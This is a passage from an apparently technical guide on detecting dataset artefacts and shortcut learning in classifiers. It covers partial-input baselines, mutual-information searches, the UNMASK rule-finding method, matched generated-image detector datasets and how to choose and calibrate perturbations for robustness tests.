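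3. Use PGD to make the result harder for the current network.
4. Train the network on the result, then keep the picture as a possible background for the next step.

A network that answers according to the background will often be wrong on such pictures, so training pushes it to look at the sign.

The finished classifier got 95.9% on photographs of real signs, compared with 98% for the same network design trained on photographs. When trained with ordinary random backgrounds and no PGD, it got 72.0%. Other researchers had trained on 100,000 generated signs with realistic roadside backgrounds and got 79.2%, so making the training images difficult mattered more than making them realistic.

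Jin and Rinard then used PGD to alter only the background behind the sign. The accuracy of the network trained on photographs fell quickly as the limit on these changes rose, and eventually reached zero. In the hardest setting, which started from another sign's picture and put no limit on changes to the background, only the full synthetic method kept reasonable accuracy.

The comparison favours the synthetic classifier in two ways. The test signs were drawings like those in its training data, and the other network was already at a disadvantage on them before any attack. The synthetic classifier had also been trained on PGD perturbations. Versions trained without PGD or without the recycled backgrounds also failed in the hardest setting, so synthetic data alone was not enough to produce the result.

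### How both findings can hold

Singh and colleagues trained their synthetic models only on generated pictures, without adversarial training. Huang and colleagues added generated pictures to photographs and perturbed every training picture. The photographs and perturbations supplied noise and fine variation, so the generated pictures did not have to, but they could still contribute new poses, shapes and scenes.

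The training method affects worst-case robustness far more than whether the training pictures are generated or photographed. Huang and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, trained with generated pictures, kept 73% of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The ordinary ConvNeXt in Singh and colleagues' tests, trained on photographs, kept 20% under PGD at 1/255. Mixing photographs into ordinary training helped much less. It brought CLIP back to the level of a model trained on photographs, which was still only 0.12 under FGSM.

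A model seems to be most fragile to changes that neither its pictures nor its training method included. Jin and Rinard varied the background aggressively, and their classifier withstood changes to it. The generated pictures in Singh and colleagues' study varied in shape and setting but had little noise or compression, and models trained on them handled new settings much better than damaged pixels. If this pattern holds, a tester needs to know what varied in training before concluding much from the label "synthetic".

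### Newer generators

Singh and colleagues' synthetic models were trained on pictures from early versions of Stable Diffusion. Several results suggest that better-looking pictures from later generators do not automatically close the gap with models trained on photographs.

*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) trained the same network separately on 130,000 pictures from each of four generators and tested it on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Pictures from version 1.5 gave 59.2% accuracy, and pictures from the newer XL version gave 52.8%. The paper suggests that accuracy was lower because newer models produce less varied pictures, which agrees with the low coverage that Adamkiewicz and colleagues found.

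To isolate the effect of the autoencoder, Adamkiewicz and colleagues also passed real photographs through it, trained a classifier on the results and tested the classifier on untouched photographs. With Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder, accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%. For classifiers that saw only high frequencies, it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. The autoencoder of FLUX, a generator released two years later, gave almost the same result, 37.7%. Detailed captions also did little to help, though they improved the overall structure of the pictures. If lost fine detail contributes to Singh and colleagues' corruption results, a newer generator of this type may well have the same problem, though these tests used only unperturbed photographs.

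The benefit of mixing generated pictures with photographs seems to carry over better to real pictures. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that further training a ResNet-50 on half generated and half ImageNet pictures improved its accuracy on real pictures with shifted conditions, without significantly reducing its accuracy on ImageNet.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, examine how much a classifier's good score on generated pictures can guarantee about its performance on real ones. If some real pictures lie in a region where the generator never produces anything, a flexible enough classifier can follow the best possible rule on every generated picture and the opposite rule in that region. No score computed from generated pictures will reveal this, however many there are and however closely they resemble real ones. A guarantee becomes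 possible if the classifier's output can change only at a limited rate as the picture changes. The guarantee then depends on how many real pictures lie close enough to a generated one.

One classifier was deliberately built as a worst case, with 32,200 pictures from four current generators, each the counterpart of an ImageNet photograph. It was wrong on 0.5% of the generated pictures and 99.25% of the real ones. Among networks with ordinary training, those that made more errors on generated pictures also tended to make more on photographs. A generated test set can therefore help developers compare models, but they still need photographs to measure how well any one model works.

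## Finding candidate artefacts in the training data

A training set contains too many patterns to perturb one at a time, so the search for an artefact usually starts with the data. The easiest check is to find out how people made it. A tester can then compare the classes on properties that should not matter, and after that train a model on examples with the real evidence removed.

### How people made the data

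Many artefacts come straight from the instructions given to crowd workers. For SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, workers were given a sentence (the premise) and wrote hypotheses that must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction). The model's task is to predict which label applies. The workers' guidelines gave a sample premise about two dogs running through a field, with the hypotheses "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). Gururangan and colleagues found the same habits throughout the dataset, where workers turned dogs into animals and beaches into "outdoors" to write entailments, and added a purpose or a cause to write neutral sentences.

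Language models produce similar artefacts when given the same instructions as human annotators. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Many of the words that predicted the label were in the prompt, such as "There" in GPT-4's entailments and "couch" in Mistral's contradictions.

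It also helps to check whether all the classes came from the same sources. In the fake-news corpus that Verma audited, all 21,417 real articles came from one news agency, and the 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. No publisher appears in both classes, so training cannot distinguish a rule based on truth from one based on house style.

### Comparing the classes

Gururangan and colleagues looked for giveaway words with pointwise mutual information:

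PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class)) ]

The score is zero if a word is as common in one class as in the whole dataset, and rises as the word becomes more concentrated in that class. A word that occurs only twice can score high by chance, so they added 100 to every count before calculating. They also compared sentence lengths. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 words, while 60% of entailments had 7 or fewer, apparently because workers often wrote an entailment by deleting words from the premise. A tester might compare the loudness or length of recordings in the same way.

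When the data comes in separate fields, a program can rank all of them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, did this for encrypted internet traffic, where classifiers try to identify the app or malware that sent a packet. For each field X and label Y they computed the adjusted mutual information:

AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I])

I(X; Y) measures how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, H is the total uncertainty in the field or the label, and E[I] is the average I when the labels are shuffled at random. Subtracting E[I] corrects for fields with a different value in almost every packet, which would otherwise look informative by chance.

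Someone who knows the subject then has to judge the top-ranked fields, since a strong association may be legitimate. Packet timestamps, for example, are suspicious because they can identify a mobile app in one collection but become useless once a device randomises them. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing absolute values with relative ones and checking whether the association drops.

### The partial-input baseline

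Comparing properties one by one covers only those that somebody thought of. A partial-input baseline leaves the search to a model. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose a part of the input that should not be enough to give the answer.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training examples.
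4. Measure its accuracy on the shortened test examples.

For natural language inference, researchers usually give the classifier only the hypothesis. Someone who reads only "The young boy is crying" cannot know whether it contradicts the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The table compares it with always guessing the most common label. MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, has one test set from the same kinds of text as its training set and another from different kinds.

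| Test set | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, different kinds of text | 52.3% | 35.2% |

SNLI's hypotheses contain patterns that predict the label, so a model can get two thirds of the test set right without doing the task.

The patterns were stronger in text written by language models. Proebsting and Poliak's more capable classifier, based on the language model BERT, scored 72% on SNLI's hypotheses and between 86% and 96% on the three generated versions. GPT-4 repeated phrases such as "swimming in a pool", which appeared in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. Wrong labels do not explain the higher scores, at least for GPT-4, because Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of its labels in a sample, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's. A classifier trained on the human-written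 hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on new human-written ones, which suggests that GPT-4 used many of the same patterns as the crowd workers, but more consistently.

A bug that leaks the labels could also produce a high score. Verma checked for this with a negative control, a test that should show no effect, by training the fake-news classifier on randomly shuffled labels. Its score for ranking fake articles above real ones fell to 0.497, where 0.5 is chance.

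### What a successful baseline leaves open

A model trained on whole examples could use the artefact, the real evidence or both. To find out which, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. But the hard examples may be harder for other reasons too, and the model must have used the premise to get most of them right.

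Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took 300 SNLI examples that a simple model had answered correctly, most likely with the help of artefacts, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one example, a girl walking an ox through a green field became a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, which changed "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" from a contradiction to an entailment. A model that ignored the premise would keep giving the old answer. They trained RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, on whole SNLI examples. It gave the new correct answer for 76% to 90% of the examples in five of the six kinds of label change, but for only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment.

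The title's "they don't" is too strong, because although RoBERTa clearly used the premise, it still failed on about a quarter of the edited examples, and artefacts could account for some of those failures. Srikanth and Rudinger treat a successful baseline as a warning that needs a follow-up test. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same principle to language models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It moves a suspected cue within the record of the agent's actions and leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer comes from moving the cue.

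Baselines are harder to interpret when the model already knows a lot. *MedQA-MM* (2026) tested existing models on medical questions with images. They averaged 62.63% with the full input, 53.96% without the image and 29.71% with only the answer options. Some of the 53.96% may come from medical knowledge rather than artefacts. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that reasoning models given only the answer options sometimes used shallow tricks and sometimes inferred the missing question and answered it. Inferring the question takes skill, so a high score from the options alone does not prove that the dataset is flawed.

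### A fake-news corpus that needs no articles

In Verma's audit, the partial input was each article's subject field, a single label from outside the text. Real articles have one of two values, "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones have one of six others. A classifier given only this field got an F1 score of 1.000 with a vocabulary of nine words. The results of any study that includes the field among its inputs therefore can't show how well its model classifies articles from their text.

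Duplicates were another problem. With an ordinary random split, 19.37% of test articles appeared word for word in the training set, so a model could get them right from memory.

Verma also recommends training on a very small sample. The text classifier reached an F1 of 0.933 when trained on 543 articles, 2% of the training set. Judging whether a news story is true normally requires outside evidence, so such a high score from so few examples suggests that the classifier is using something simpler.

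### Compression and size in detector datasets

In GenImage, a dataset for detecting generated images, the photographs are JPEGs and the fakes are PNGs. Grommelt and colleagues found the same mismatch in five other such datasets. In one, the makers had re-saved the photographs as PNGs, which hides the difference in file type but keeps the JPEG compression traces. Photographs also came in many sizes, whereas each generator produced images of one fixed size.

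Size can remain a cue even if a detector first shrinks every picture to 224 × 224 pixels. A typical GenImage photograph is about 450 pixels on each side and a picture from the generator GLIDE is 256, so the photograph shrinks more and the resizing leaves different traces. Grommelt and colleagues found that several detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated pictures they were trained on. The BigGAN detector, trained on 128 × 128 generated pictures, labelled most photographs correctly except very small ones. They could see this pattern only in detectors trained with matched compression, because JPEG traces were such a strong cue in the original detectors that photographs of every size got the right label.

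Grommelt and colleagues had already matched the format by retraining at JPEG quality 96. To match the size as well, they used three generators that produce 512 × 512 pictures and chose photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side. This left about 75,000 of the 320,000 training pictures. The table gives average accuracy across pictures from all eight generators.

| Detector and test | Original training set | Matched training set |
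|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, format and size matched | 71.68% | 82.74% |
| Swin-T (a transformer), format and size matched | 74.09% | 85.83% |
| ResNet50 on pictures compressed to quality 95, format matched | 53.91% | 67.17% |
| ResNet50 on pictures compressed to quality 60, format matched | 50.58% | 55.07% |

Accuracy on other generators rose by about 11 points, even though the detectors had less than a quarter of the data. Matching the format alone improved it only slightly, so most of the gain came after matching the size too. But detectors trained on Stable Diffusion pictures lost about 7 points on pictures from Wukong, which also outputs 512 × 512 pictures. The earlier score had probably been too high because both sets shared a size cue.

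Matching two properties can leave other artefacts in a dataset. Stable Diffusion was trained on a different photo collection from the one in GenImage, so a detector could still learn the difference in style. It could also learn the hidden watermark that some generators add.

A common precaution is to save every picture in the same way, as Nebioglu and colleagues did with identical JPEG settings. But if the photographs were already JPEGs, this compresses them a second time, while the generated pictures are compressed only once. Grommelt and colleagues warn that this difference can itself become a cue.

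Matching the formats can also change the apparent result of a robustness test. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, matching them left the ranking of the detectors unchanged but altered the trend under compression. Some of the odd behaviour remained, as one detector still became better at ranking BigGAN fakes above photographs under heavy compression, with its score rising from 0.879 to 0.979. The audit attributes this to how these small, enlarged pictures react to compression.

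### UNMASK, an automated search

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for artefacts that text classifiers may learn, from proposing patterns to checking whether a model uses them. Its main test used MultiNLI and two models trained on it, BERT and RoBERTa.

**Proposing rules.** The language model GPT-4o was given batches of unlabelled examples from a sample of 5,000 and asked for surface patterns that the task does not logically require. Each proposed rule had to include a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example. One rule, for negation, checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 words such as "never", "not" or "didn't". Because the rules are code, they can be run on the whole sample and always give the same answers. GPT-4o proposed 625 rules. Removing duplicates, repairing faulty code and merging rules that matched nearly the same examples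 left 172.

To test whether a rule was associated with a label, the program counted how many examples matched the rule, the label, both or neither. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an association at least this strong if the two were unrelated, and the odds ratio measures the size of the association. The negation rule matched 31.6% of contradictions and about 14% of other pairs (calculated from the published figures). The odds are 0.316/0.684 = 0.46 for contradictions and 0.14/0.86 = 0.16 for the rest, a ratio of about 2.8 (published as 2.86). The paper's introduction gives 2.86 for the word "never" alone, but its tables give it for the whole negation rule.

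Testing 172 rules against three labels takes 516 tests, and about 26 would pass at the usual 5% level by chance. The program therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results to 5%. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k results.

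The program retested each surviving rule on the 30% of the sample it had held out and dropped any that failed. It also dropped rules that matched nearly every example of a label or predicted the label poorly. It scored the rest on odds ratio, coverage and precision, and kept the top ten.

The program then tested each model on examples where the rule pointed to the wrong label, such as entailments containing "not". If the model predicted "contradiction" more often for these than for examples without the pattern, the rule went on to the next stage. All ten rules passed for both models. This test cannot prove that a model uses the pattern, because sentences with "not" may also differ from others in other ways.

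GPT-4o rewrote matching examples to remove the pattern and keep the correct label. The program ran the rule again to confirm that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B checked the label. Rejected edits went back to GPT-4o with feedback. A person who reviewed 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the right label.

**Measuring the shift.** For each pair of original x and edited version x′, the program calculated

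Δp = p(label | x′) − p(label | x)

where p is the model's probability for the label that the rule predicts. A rule counted as confirmed if the average fell by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01. The table shows six of the ten rules.

| Rule | Predicts | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average shift, BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 points | Both |
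| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 points | BERT |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 points | BERT |
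| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 points | Neither |

In all, the program confirmed nine rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa, although both models learned from the same data.

The rule with the highest odds ratio failed for both models, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as evidence that neither uses it, but this conclusion is weakly supported. BERT's average shift was well past the 3-point limit, but with only 27 pairs, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The odds ratio is also uncertain, because the published percentages imply that only about six held-out examples matched the rule.

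The nine confirmed rules also amount to fewer than nine separate shortcuts, because three of them measure word overlap in different ways and most of the others involve negation. When an example matched several rules, GPT-4o removed the patterns together, so each shift is an upper limit on the effect of one pattern.

The program found ten rules in each of two film review datasets. Most were lists of words such as "terrible" or "superb", and the average odds ratios were about 5. Five rules in one dataset and eight in the other matched enough examples to be tested, and none of these changed BERT's answers significantly. The average shifts were 0.26 and 0.67 points.

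Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the opinion that the model is supposed to detect. BERT may still use these words, since an edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to express the criticism in some other way, and BERT evidently handled the replacement. The result is still a useful check on the method, because a search based on odds ratios alone would have flagged these words as artefacts.

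The confirmed rules can also help developers repair a model by rebalancing or reweighting the groups of training examples that the rules define. The best repair raised BERT's accuracy on the HANS test from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. In HANS, the two sentences in each pair share most of their words, but only half the pairs are entailments.

In a collection of online comments labelled toxic or harmless, the rules picked out mentions of six of the eight religious, racial and other identities that annotators had marked by hand. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups balanced by these rules raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% earlier researchers achieved with the hand-marked groups. A simple list of giveaway words, put through the same statistical tests, gave 68.2%. With another repair method, the simple list gave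 69.3% and the rules 66.0%, so the more elaborate search does not always give better results.

### Artefacts that nobody can name

UNMASK finds only patterns that can be written as a line of code. It misses differences in topic or style, though a model can learn a lot from them. In the fake-news corpus, Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the most influence on the classifier, including "said", "video", "image" and the days of the week, but the classifier's F1 score fell only from 0.981 to 0.926. The classifier had learned a whole manner of writing, which deleting a list of words could not remove.

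Testing a model on data that differs from its training data can reveal such an artefact without identifying it. Verma trained models on some subjects and tested them on others, keeping the ratio of fake to real articles the same. The best simple classifier's F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.943. The F1 of DistilBERT, a more powerful language model, fell from 0.999 to 0.689, although it scored 0.9995 on validation articles from the training subjects. Splitting the articles by date instead had almost no effect, presumably because the publishers' styles stayed the same.

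Verma also tried the models on LIAR, a separate collection of political statements checked by journalists. None did better than calling every statement true. The statements average 18 words and the articles average 415, so the difference in length may explain part of the failure.

### Rules that combine several features

A dataset can contain artefacts even if a partial-input baseline fails, because an artefact may lie in the combination of two parts of the input. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis in SNLI, so that the pair of code words determined the label.

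| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so a baseline that sees only one sentence can't use its code word to predict the label. A model that sees both sentences can use the two code words together to score 100% without understanding either sentence.

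They found a milder case in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when they added the last noun of the premise, which amounts to solving 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. For example, when the added noun was "camera", it correctly judged "The young boy is crying" to be a contradiction. In the training set, children near a camera are usually smiling. Some of these nouns may be genuine evidence, but one word is rarely enough for a person to decide.

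The same problem affects searches that rank one feature at a time. Wang and colleagues argue that any feature a model uses as a shortcut must have some association with the label. The code words are a counterexample, since none of them is individually associated with the label. The balanced set of landbirds and waterbirds is another, since the background and the generator's trace predicted the bird only in combination.

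UNMASK's rules can join two conditions, but only in combinations that GPT-4o proposes. Testing every pair of the 172 rules against three labels would take 44,118 tests, and testing every set of three would take about 2.5 million. In a sample of 5,000, many of these combinations would match too few examples to test.

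## Choosing a perturbation, setting its strength and scoring the result

The choice of perturbation depends mostly on the suspected artefact. A tester who suspects a compression trace needs to change fine detail, and one who suspects a stock phrase needs to change the wording. Nearly every perturbation also damages something besides the artefact.

| Family | What it changes | Artefacts it can reveal | What it may destroy by accident |
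|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | Every pixel or sound sample, by a small random amount | Reliance on features that are unnaturally free of noise, as in rendered data | Fine texture, quiet sounds |
| Blur and compression | Fine detail; compression also adds traces of its own | Differences in file history, high-frequency generator traces | Fur, hairline cracks, small print |
| Removal of a frequency band | All waves within one range of frequencies | Grids left by upsampling, a hum in recordings | Real texture at the same frequencies |
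| Replacement of a region | One part of a picture, recording or text | Hospital tokens, watermarks, backgrounds | Useful context; the patch may also become a cue |
| Rewording | Spelling, word choice or sentence structure | Giveaway words, stock phrases | The meaning, or the difficulty of the question |
| Worst-case search | Whatever the model is most sensitive to | A fragile direction, though not its cause | Little at a small size limit; real evidence at a large one |

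A faint pattern spread over the whole picture can survive heavy pixel noise, so removing the pattern's frequencies is a better test. A Fourier heat map can help the tester choose which frequencies to remove.

Some perturbations add an artefact instead of removing one. When Grommelt and colleagues re-saved generated pictures as JPEGs, they gave those pictures the trace that their detectors associated with photographs. If possible, a tester should both add the artefact to examples that lack it and remove it from examples that have it.

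### Checking that the answer is unchanged

Before running the model, the tester should check that people still give the original answer when they see the perturbed input. For text, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes asking people whether the altered passage keeps the original meaning, on a scale from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"), and accepting a perturbation only if the average is at least 4. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) compares how accurately people classify the original and altered texts. If they do significantly worse on the altered texts, many of the changes have probably altered the right answer. Comparing accuracy suits a perturbation test better than rating meaning, since a film review can change slightly in meaning and still be negative.

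In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied typos, extra spaces, added context and paraphrases to eight standard tests of language models, then used both a model and people to check whether the altered questions still contained all the information needed to answer them. The model checked 100 examples of each perturbation on each test, and three experts labelled 35 examples of each of the riskiest perturbations, such as typos and merged words. Of the examples judged, 99.8% kept all of this information.

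A perturbation can make a question easier without changing its answer. Paraphrasing questions with the language model GPT-4o barely lowered most models' scores and sometimes raised them. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may cope well with paraphrase, or that GPT-4o may have put the questions into more standard language. A tester who uses a language model to remove a stock phrase faces the same uncertainty.

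### Using several strengths

Testing at a single strength can miss a difference between models. In the two-feature example, the model that relied on the artefact and the model that ignored it had almost the same accuracy at noise of 0.1, but their accuracies differed by 20 points at 0.3. The strengths tested should therefore range from one that has no effect to one that reduces accuracy to chance.

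*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* uses five strengths for each corruption. Geirhos used up to eight, for example lowering contrast from 100% to 1%.

When accuracy is close to chance, it is worth checking which answers the model gives as well as how many are correct. Geirhos found that under strong uniform noise, one network answered "bottle" for almost every picture. Always answering "bottle" scores 6.25% on a test set with equal numbers of 16 classes, but on a set made up mostly of bottles it would make the model look very robust.

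Different families of perturbation have no common unit of strength, so a blur 3 pixels wide can't be ranked against noise of 0.1. One solution is to give every perturbation the same total length, as Yin and colleagues did with their waves. This is useful for finding the directions in which a network is sensitive. Another is to choose strengths that reduce the accuracy of people, or of a reference model, by the same amount. This is fairer for comparing kinds of damage, because two changes of the same length can remove very different amounts of evidence.

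### A change that should not matter

The test also needs a negative control, a change of similar size that leaves the suspected artefact unchanged. If the artefact is a spectral peak, the control could remove an equally strong band elsewhere. If it is a news agency's name, the control could replace some other name in the article.

Changes that should be harmless can lower accuracy surprisingly far. Romanou and colleagues padded the start and end of prompts with characters such as spaces, quotation marks and line breaks. The table shows how many points of accuracy four models from 2024 and 2025 lost, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

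| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A few stray characters can lower Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 15 points, so a 15-point drop after deleting a suspect phrase would not be strong evidence of a shortcut without a control. Each figure in the table is for the most damaging change in its family, so a family with more variants has more chances to produce a large drop.

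### Fixing the thresholds beforehand

The tester should decide in advance how large a drop counts as a failure, as UNMASK did with its 3-point limit. Someone who tries 20 harmless perturbations and treats any drop significant at the 5% level as a failure has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰).

A detector that scores each picture also needs a fixed cut-off, chosen on clean data. Suppose generated pictures score about 0.8, photographs score about 0.4, and the cut-off is 0.6. If compression lowers every score by 0.3, the detector classifies every picture as a photograph. A tester who then moved the cut-off to 0.3 would get perfect accuracy and miss the problem. Measures of how well the detector ranks generated pictures above photographs would not reveal it either, because the order of the scores has not changed.

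### Exposure and generalisation

A model may handle blurred photographs well because it was trained on many of them. Testing it on blur then measures how well it has learned to handle a kind of damage found in its training data, not whether it generalises to new kinds.

Under ImageNet-C's rules, researchers should avoid training on its corruptions and should disclose it if they do. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that leaving the exact corruptions out of training is not enough. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on pictures overlaid with slightly shifted copies of themselves, which looks rather like motion blur. These networks did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean pictures, while training with colour changes did not help.

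They then trained networks with each of the 512 combinations of nine simple edits. For each combination, they used a network's internal features to measure the distance between a corruption and the most similar training edit. This distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the network's error rate for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

A model can learn to handle a corruption that appears in only a small share of its training pictures. When the training edits were a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (stray bright or dark pixels), error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the pictures contained it. Mintun and colleagues also built a benchmark from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Training methods designed for robustness did markedly worse on it, though some still beat ordinary training.

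A tester looking for an artefact such as a learned shortcut may prefer a perturbation that was common in the model's training data, because if the model fails under it, unfamiliar input is an unlikely explanation. A tester measuring general robustness needs a perturbation that the model didn't see in training.

### LAION-C

For models trained on pictures from the web, which have already met most ordinary kinds of damage, *LAION-C* (2025) uses six distortions that hardly ever occur online:

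- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts horizontal strips of the picture and separates its colours.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as bent vertical line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with patches from other pictures.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

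The researchers sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, and removed any that showed objects from two classes. They applied each distortion at five strengths, setting the highest so that the accuracy of either people or a ViT-B network fell to chance, and choosing the others so that accuracy declined gradually. With 273 photographs per class, this produced 131,040 distorted pictures, enough to detect a 3% difference between models.

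Across 58 vision models, average accuracy on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C stayed above or close to 60% and fell little as the perturbations got stronger, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart. LAION-C was harder and separated the models better. Among nine models trained on the same web collection, accuracy on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27%, compared with about 10% on other benchmarks of unusual pictures.

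A model might struggle with a distorted image simply because the distortion destroys the information the model needs. To check this, the researchers trained one of the strongest models further on distorted ImageNet pictures.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
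| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

At least two thirds of the Stickers pictures therefore still contained enough information to identify the class, though the original model could use it in only a quarter. The retrained model probably uses cues that people would not, so its accuracy measures the remaining evidence and is not a fair target for other models.

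Nineteen people also took part, completing 11,400 trials in total. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The best models far outperformed the best people on Stickers, Geometric Shapes and Luminance Checkerboard. They did about as well as the best people on the other three, although people beat every model on the strongest Vertical Lines. In 2018, Geirhos had found that people did better than models on nearly every distortion tested. The comparison uses the best model and the best person for each condition, which slightly favours the models because there were 58 of them and only 19 people.

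The models often made mistakes on different pictures than people did. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same pictures. The researchers think the models use several cues, probably including the background, so matching human accuracy doesn't rule out shortcuts.

### Deleting part of an input

Covering a suspicious region to see whether the model's answer changes can mislead, because the cover itself can change the answer. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs. As they removed more patches, a ResNet-50 increasingly answered "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", apparently responding to the pattern of black squares. Its answers changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. With a quarter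 of the picture covered, its answers were mostly unrelated to the original subject.

A vision transformer can avoid this problem because it processes a picture as a set of patches, each with its position attached, so the tester can leave patches out instead of painting over them. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested often gave the same answer when large parts of the picture were missing. Training the ResNet on pictures with half their patches blacked out also helped, but it produced a different network, which may not share the original's shortcuts.

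Hooker and colleagues had proposed retraining for a different purpose, to check methods that rank pixels by importance. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), deletes the top-ranked pixels from every picture and trains a new network on the result. In a small example with 16 features, only four contained any information about the label. Deleting the other twelve before these four quickly lowered the original model's accuracy, but retrained models lost no accuracy until all twelve were gone. The formula for the data suggests why the original model depended on the twelve, although no model needed to. All 16 features shared some noise, and the original model could use the twelve to cancel it out in the other four.

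The shape of the deleted area also matters. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) trained networks to identify bird species after deleting half of each picture at random. Accuracy was 71.0% when the deleted half consisted of scattered single pixels and 28.2% when it was one solid rectangle, because a missing pixel can be inferred from its neighbours. A control patch should therefore have the same size and shape as the suspect region. They also found that blurring an importance map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the model.

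If a model may be relying on a watermark or metal token, a reasonable test is to fill that region with content that could plausibly appear there, do the same elsewhere in the picture, and compare the effects on the model's output. The difference between the two effects is better evidence of a shortcut than the effect of covering the watermark or token alone.

### When a weak attack looks like robustness

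A worst-case search that finds no errors may have missed ones that exist. Projected gradient descent (PGD), for example, needs a gradient that points towards errors. If a model has errors near an input but its gradient is useless for finding them, this is called gradient masking.

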